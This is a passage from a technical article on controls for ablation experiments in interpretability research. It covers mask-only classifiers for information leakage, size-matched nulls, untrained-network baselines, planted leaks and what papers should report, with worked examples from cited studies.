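$$\log_2 n+\alpha\log_2\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{n-1}$$

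Rong and colleagues' mask-only classifier reached almost 80% accuracy on ten classes. By this formula, the masks contained nearly 2 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much larger the leak might be. If every mask makes one class 68% likely, the leak is 0.096 bits. If 36% of the masks reveal the class and the rest reveal nothing, the best accuracy is again 68% ($0.36+0.64\cdot 0.5$), but the leak is 0.36 bits. Log loss distinguishes the two cases. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses it to find secrets that computer systems reveal through observable behaviour, such as a server's replies. The leak, measured as mutual information, equals the log loss of the best constant prediction minus the log loss of the best possible predictor. A trained classifier can at most match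 that predictor, so its improvement over the constant prediction on new data is a lower bound on the leak, apart from sampling error. Log loss also works better when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the labels are "yes", a classifier can be right 90% of the time without learning anything from the mask.

Class information in the mask affects the test only if the altered input reveals the mask. It always does if a reserved symbol marks the removed features, because anyone can then read off the exact mask, as Ellinson and colleagues point out.

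If an experimenter uses one mask and one constant for every prompt, this classifier will do no better than guessing, whatever else is wrong. It will therefore miss a backup head, a mask that a search has fitted to the whole task, and any fact that all the prompts share. It also can't detect spoofing.

### Damage that any disturbance would cause

Spoofing makes a component look important because the network reacts badly to the replacement. A common control ablates a random set of components of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* draws its random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks, and scores the circuit by

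$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. On most of the six tasks, removing circuits of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing the random sets. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of ranking components and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many of the same MLP blocks, which the model seems to need for almost anything.

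Random components can also be too easy to beat. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) ablated 11 random neurons, and the probability of the right word stayed at 99.8% of its original value, so nearly any neuron that contributes to the prediction would pass. Other random sets can be too hard to beat. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that removing random layers from a small Qwen model did more harm on average than removing the same number of chosen layers. Some random sets were especially harmful because they included critical early layers.

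A random control is more informative when it closely matches the ablated features. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 internal features associated with a model correcting itself partway through an answer, and the rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. The rate rose slightly, to 4.2%, when the ablation was repeated on the same prompts with three sets of 26 random features that had similar activation statistics. The drop is small, but merely disturbing active features doesn't seem to explain it.

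Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, also kept the location fixed. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar x$ is the same as adding $\Delta=\bar x-x$ to the residual stream. For the control, or *null*, they added the same numbers in shuffled order. If $\Delta$ is $(3,-1,0)$, for example, the null might add $(0,3,-1)$. This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The block's output stays in the stream, so the null is only a partial ablation. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, losing the block's information was no worse than adding an equal amount of noise.

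They tested each block on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with ten shuffles. In the smallest model, the most damaging ablation reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and its shuffled version reduced it by 1.29. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the real ablations did 0.016 points less damage than the shuffled ones, with a 90% interval from 0.044 less to 0.016 more. A ranking of blocks by ablation damage would therefore mostly reflect how sensitive the network is at each location.

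A null that always matched the real ablation would be useless, so Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers that use only attention:

| Model | Average damage from ablating one block, in points | Blocks where real and null damage reliably differ | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

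The content share compares the typical difference between real and null damage with the typical damage itself, after correcting for noise. It would be 0 if the nulls reproduced every block's damage. By this measure MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T, so its near-perfect match is partly because no single block matters much.

The null can do more damage than the ablation it is meant to match. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4, probably because shuffling moved large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null on MambaVision, which keeps each number in its place and flips signs at random, and got the same overall result.

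A control also needs more than one shuffle. In Swin-T's first block, the real ablation seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than the null with a single shuffle, but only 0.32 more with ten. *DV-Lens* (2026) reports that editing selected columns of a model's weights succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random columns of similar size. The gap is large and averaged over 144 settings, but each comparison used only one random draw, so there is no estimate of how much the gap would vary across draws.

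Size-matched nulls reveal damage that has little to do with a component's content. They don't reveal a leak that keeps the output intact, because real and null damage will both be small if other blocks compensate. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Applying matched disturbances to all six blocks, shuffled in a way that preserved their alignment, lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points. The difference shows that the blocks' content mattered, which ablating them one at a time had hidden.

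### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and reportedly asked it to judge the people's emotions. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

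*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem and more. It collects cases in which a standard method gives a plausible explanation of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Maps of important pixels can still look sensible. Sparse autoencoders find features that seem to have a meaning, and searches for circuits or for matching algorithms can succeed. The proposed control is to run the entire analysis on untrained copies of the network and compare the scores. With $B$ untrained copies, the p-value is

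$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained network}\}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, $\hat p=1/21\approx 0.048$.

The researchers applied this to linear decoders of film-review sentiment in BERT, an older language model. Decoding accuracy was far above chance at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer was it statistically distinguishable from the accuracy for 100 untrained copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed from the untrained copies. The trained layers may still contain this information. Much of it is already in the words, and random layers pass it on, so comparing a layer's accuracy with chance can attribute to the network information that was already in its input.

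In a third test, the researchers decoded the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The control shows that the trained layers do add something here, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Methods can pass this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models and in untrained versions of them. Qwen scored 0.801 trained and 0.608 untrained, and none of the 175 features tested in the untrained version reached the threshold of 0.75. In untrained Mistral, 11 features did, although a separate, unsupervised search found only one feature, and that feature made no sense. The study used a single random start for each model, so by the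 formula above it couldn't have given a p-value below 0.5 on its own.

For ablation, this control is most useful when a search chooses the mask. If the same pruning finds an equally small circuit in an untrained network, the result comes from the mask rather than from anything the network learned. A common faithfulness score is unreliable for this comparison because it divides by the difference between the intact and the fully ablated model, which is close to zero in a network that can't do the task. Using the task loss instead avoids that problem.

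An untrained network has no backup heads and no later layers trained to oppose earlier ones, so using one as a control can't expose leaks that depend on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing this control "a low bar". It recommends other comparisons, such as randomising one block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the network.

### Planting a leak on purpose

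A control may detect no leak because there is none or because it can't detect the one that is there. Planting a known leak can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a researcher alters a fraction $q$ of the masks so that one extra blank pixel indicates the class, and leaves the rest uninformative. A classifier that learns the code will be right $(1+q)/2$ of the time. On 1,000 items, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The researcher would detect the leak about 94% of the time if $q$ is 10%, but only about a quarter of the time if $q$ is 3%. Readers can use these detection rates to judge how large a leak a clean result rules out, at least for leaks of this kind.

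Planted leaks have exposed a blind spot in EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues designed to catch explanations that hide the answer in the choice of features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built such explanations by selecting words statistically associated with the label they were meant to encode. Given ten words from a film review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, above the cutoff below which an explanation is flagged as a code. The words are evidence about the label, so an evaluator that checks only whether the visible words support the answer won't flag them. But they were chosen to transmit a prediction, and they needn't be the words the original model relied on.

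A detector that finds planted leaks may still miss natural ones. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier report that security tools that learn from systems with known leaks added don't transfer easily to unknown kinds of leaks. It is therefore better to plant several kinds, for example one in the mask, one in the replacement value and one in a second component that copies the first.

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced the compiler that produced the tiny transformer in the second section. Compiled networks differ from trained ones, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on them may not carry over. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) build more realistic models by training networks to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, they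 swap activations between inputs and require the output to change as the algorithm predicts. They also train the components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. The correct circuit is therefore known, but this training also removes the stray routes that make ordinary networks hard to ablate, so a method could do well on these models and still miss a backup head in GPT-2.

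*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests image explanations on a classifier trained to give a certain answer whenever a trigger is present, so the researchers know which pixels matter. They replace the pixels an explanation marks with the corresponding pixels from the same image without the trigger. This leaves no blanks in the image, so the mask can leak little information.

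A positive control of this type can also clarify what a small effect means. Kousar and Zia tested how much MambaVision's Mamba blocks depend on selecting information according to the input. Disabling selection in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, which could mean either that the model hardly uses selection or that their method didn't disable it. They then ran the same code on a small Mamba language model that had to repeat random sequences, a task that needs selection. Disabling either of two key parts removed nearly all of the model's advantage on the second copy. This showed that the method can disable selection, which makes the small effect in a single vision block more believable.

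### Other values, other subsets

Repeating an ablation with another replacement value is easy, and similar results are reassuring if the two values would leak in different ways. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that zeroing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%. That difference is smaller than the variation between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered the score by only about 6%.

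Agreement between two ablations is much weaker evidence when their replacement values are nearly the same. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages models by setting weights to zero, and it checked its results by using the average weight instead. But positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so the replacements had only 0.2% of the size of the weights they replaced. The check was therefore almost the same experiment as zeroing and was very unlikely to give a different result. The paper draws only a narrow conclusion from it.

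An average preserves whatever its prompts have in common, so at least one replacement should come from prompts that lack the fact under study. The source of the average can also change how the real ablations compare with the nulls. When Kousar and Zia gave MambaVision larger images than usual, the real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than the nulls if the averages came from images of that larger size. The difference disappeared when the averages came from normal-sized images.

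The strength of the interventions has to match as well. Kadu and colleagues compared patching one site with patching two at once. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching at first seemed to constrain at least one interaction less than single-site patching did. But only the single-site patches had pushed activations beyond their values on either prompt. When both kinds of patch covered the same range, the count fell to 9.

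Changing the subset means removing likely backup components together, as with MambaVision's attention blocks, and leaving random parts of the supposedly irrelevant network switched on. The second test is hardest when those parts are chosen adversarially. Paraphrasing is a similar test for codes in text.

### Why a failed search proves so little

If a classifier consistently predicts the class from new masks better than chance, the masks must be leaking information about the class. If it fails, there may still be a leak that this classifier couldn't learn to use from the training data it had. The class might be encoded in a combination of many pixels that the classifier can't represent, or the leak might be too small to detect with that sample size. Fano's inequality can't rule out a leak either, because at 50% accuracy it gives a minimum of zero bits for the leaked information and no maximum.

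Trying every possible decoder wouldn't remove this asymmetry. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a representation can contain information about a variable even when no decoder can predict the variable from it alone to a required accuracy. For example, if a mask makes one class 53% likely, no decoder can reliably predict the class from the mask, but a network could still learn to use it over thousands of training images.

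A clean result is more useful when reported as an interval than as "no significant difference". Kousar and Zia decided before their main runs that a difference of up to 0.10 points between real and null damage would count as negligible, then checked whether the whole interval fell inside that margin. They admit that a fixed margin favours models whose blocks do little damage, so they also report the content share.

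Most of these controls take little compute. A mask-only classifier needs no access to the model. Testing one MambaVision block with its real ablation and six nulls on all 50,000 images took 14 minutes on older graphics cards. An untrained copy adds little computation if the analysis only reads activations, but if the analysis includes a long search, that search has to be repeated for every copy.

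Testing many components can further increase the compute needed. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, and testing each one at the 5% level would produce about eight false alarms even if nothing leaked. Kousar and Zia use the Holm correction to limit false alarms, as do Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier. It first compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/156\approx 0.0003$, then the next smallest with $0.05/155$, and so on. With untrained copies as the control, reaching the first threshold takes at least 3,119 copies. Comparing the highest score in the trained network with the highest score in each untrained copy takes less compute, because it is a single test and 20 copies are enough.

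Corrections for multiple comparisons protect against false alarms, but they make it easier to miss a real leak. A researcher checking their own experiment might reasonably follow up every suspicious component and check for the leak again on new data. A decoder chosen from 50 candidates also needs testing on new data, because the best of them will look good on the data used to pick it.

### An explanation can pass and still be wrong

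Passing all these controls doesn't establish faithfulness, because several incompatible explanations may pass them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used two methods of ranking components to find circuits for each task, and its conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. But the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks shared 56%. A circuit can therefore matter more than random components, and still do so when the replacement value changes, without being the only reasonable account of how the model does the task.

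In the OR example from the previous section, a new intervention ruled out the incomplete circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that in a large network nobody knows in advance which intervention would do this. The paper recommends that, until someone finds it, researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence.

### What a paper should report

A reader can look for a leak only if the paper describes the routes by which one could occur. At a minimum, that means:

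- **The claim and the closed routes.** State what the ablation is supposed to remove and which paths to the output the conclusion assumes are closed.
- **The replacement values.** Say which prompts they come from, how the experimenter grouped them, whether the current prompt was among them, and whether normalisation was frozen. Release the values if they were fitted.
- **The masks.** Release the mask for each input, so that others can train their own decoders. If a search chose the mask, give its objective, its settings and the number of attempts.
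- **The decoder results.** Give accuracy and log loss on new data, the class frequencies, the sample size, and the smallest planted leak that the decoder found.
- **The nulls.** Say what the random parts or untrained copies matched, how many draws there were and how much they varied.
- **The alternatives.** List every ablation and metric that the researchers tried, with results, including those that weakened the finding.

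Kadu and colleagues add that researchers should record the internal states their patches produced as well as the outputs, because those states determine which explanations the experiment could have distinguished. They also ask researchers to record which decisions they made before anyone looked at the data.

A paper should also report numerical noise, which made their own comparison with unrelated heads inconclusive. To measure rounding error, they ran everything again in a different order and with a different batch size. All 281 measurements on the published pairs were more than ten times larger than this error, but only 111 of the 268 control measurements were. The published pairs' median was about 50 times the controls', but too many control values were close to rounding error for that ratio to be reliable.
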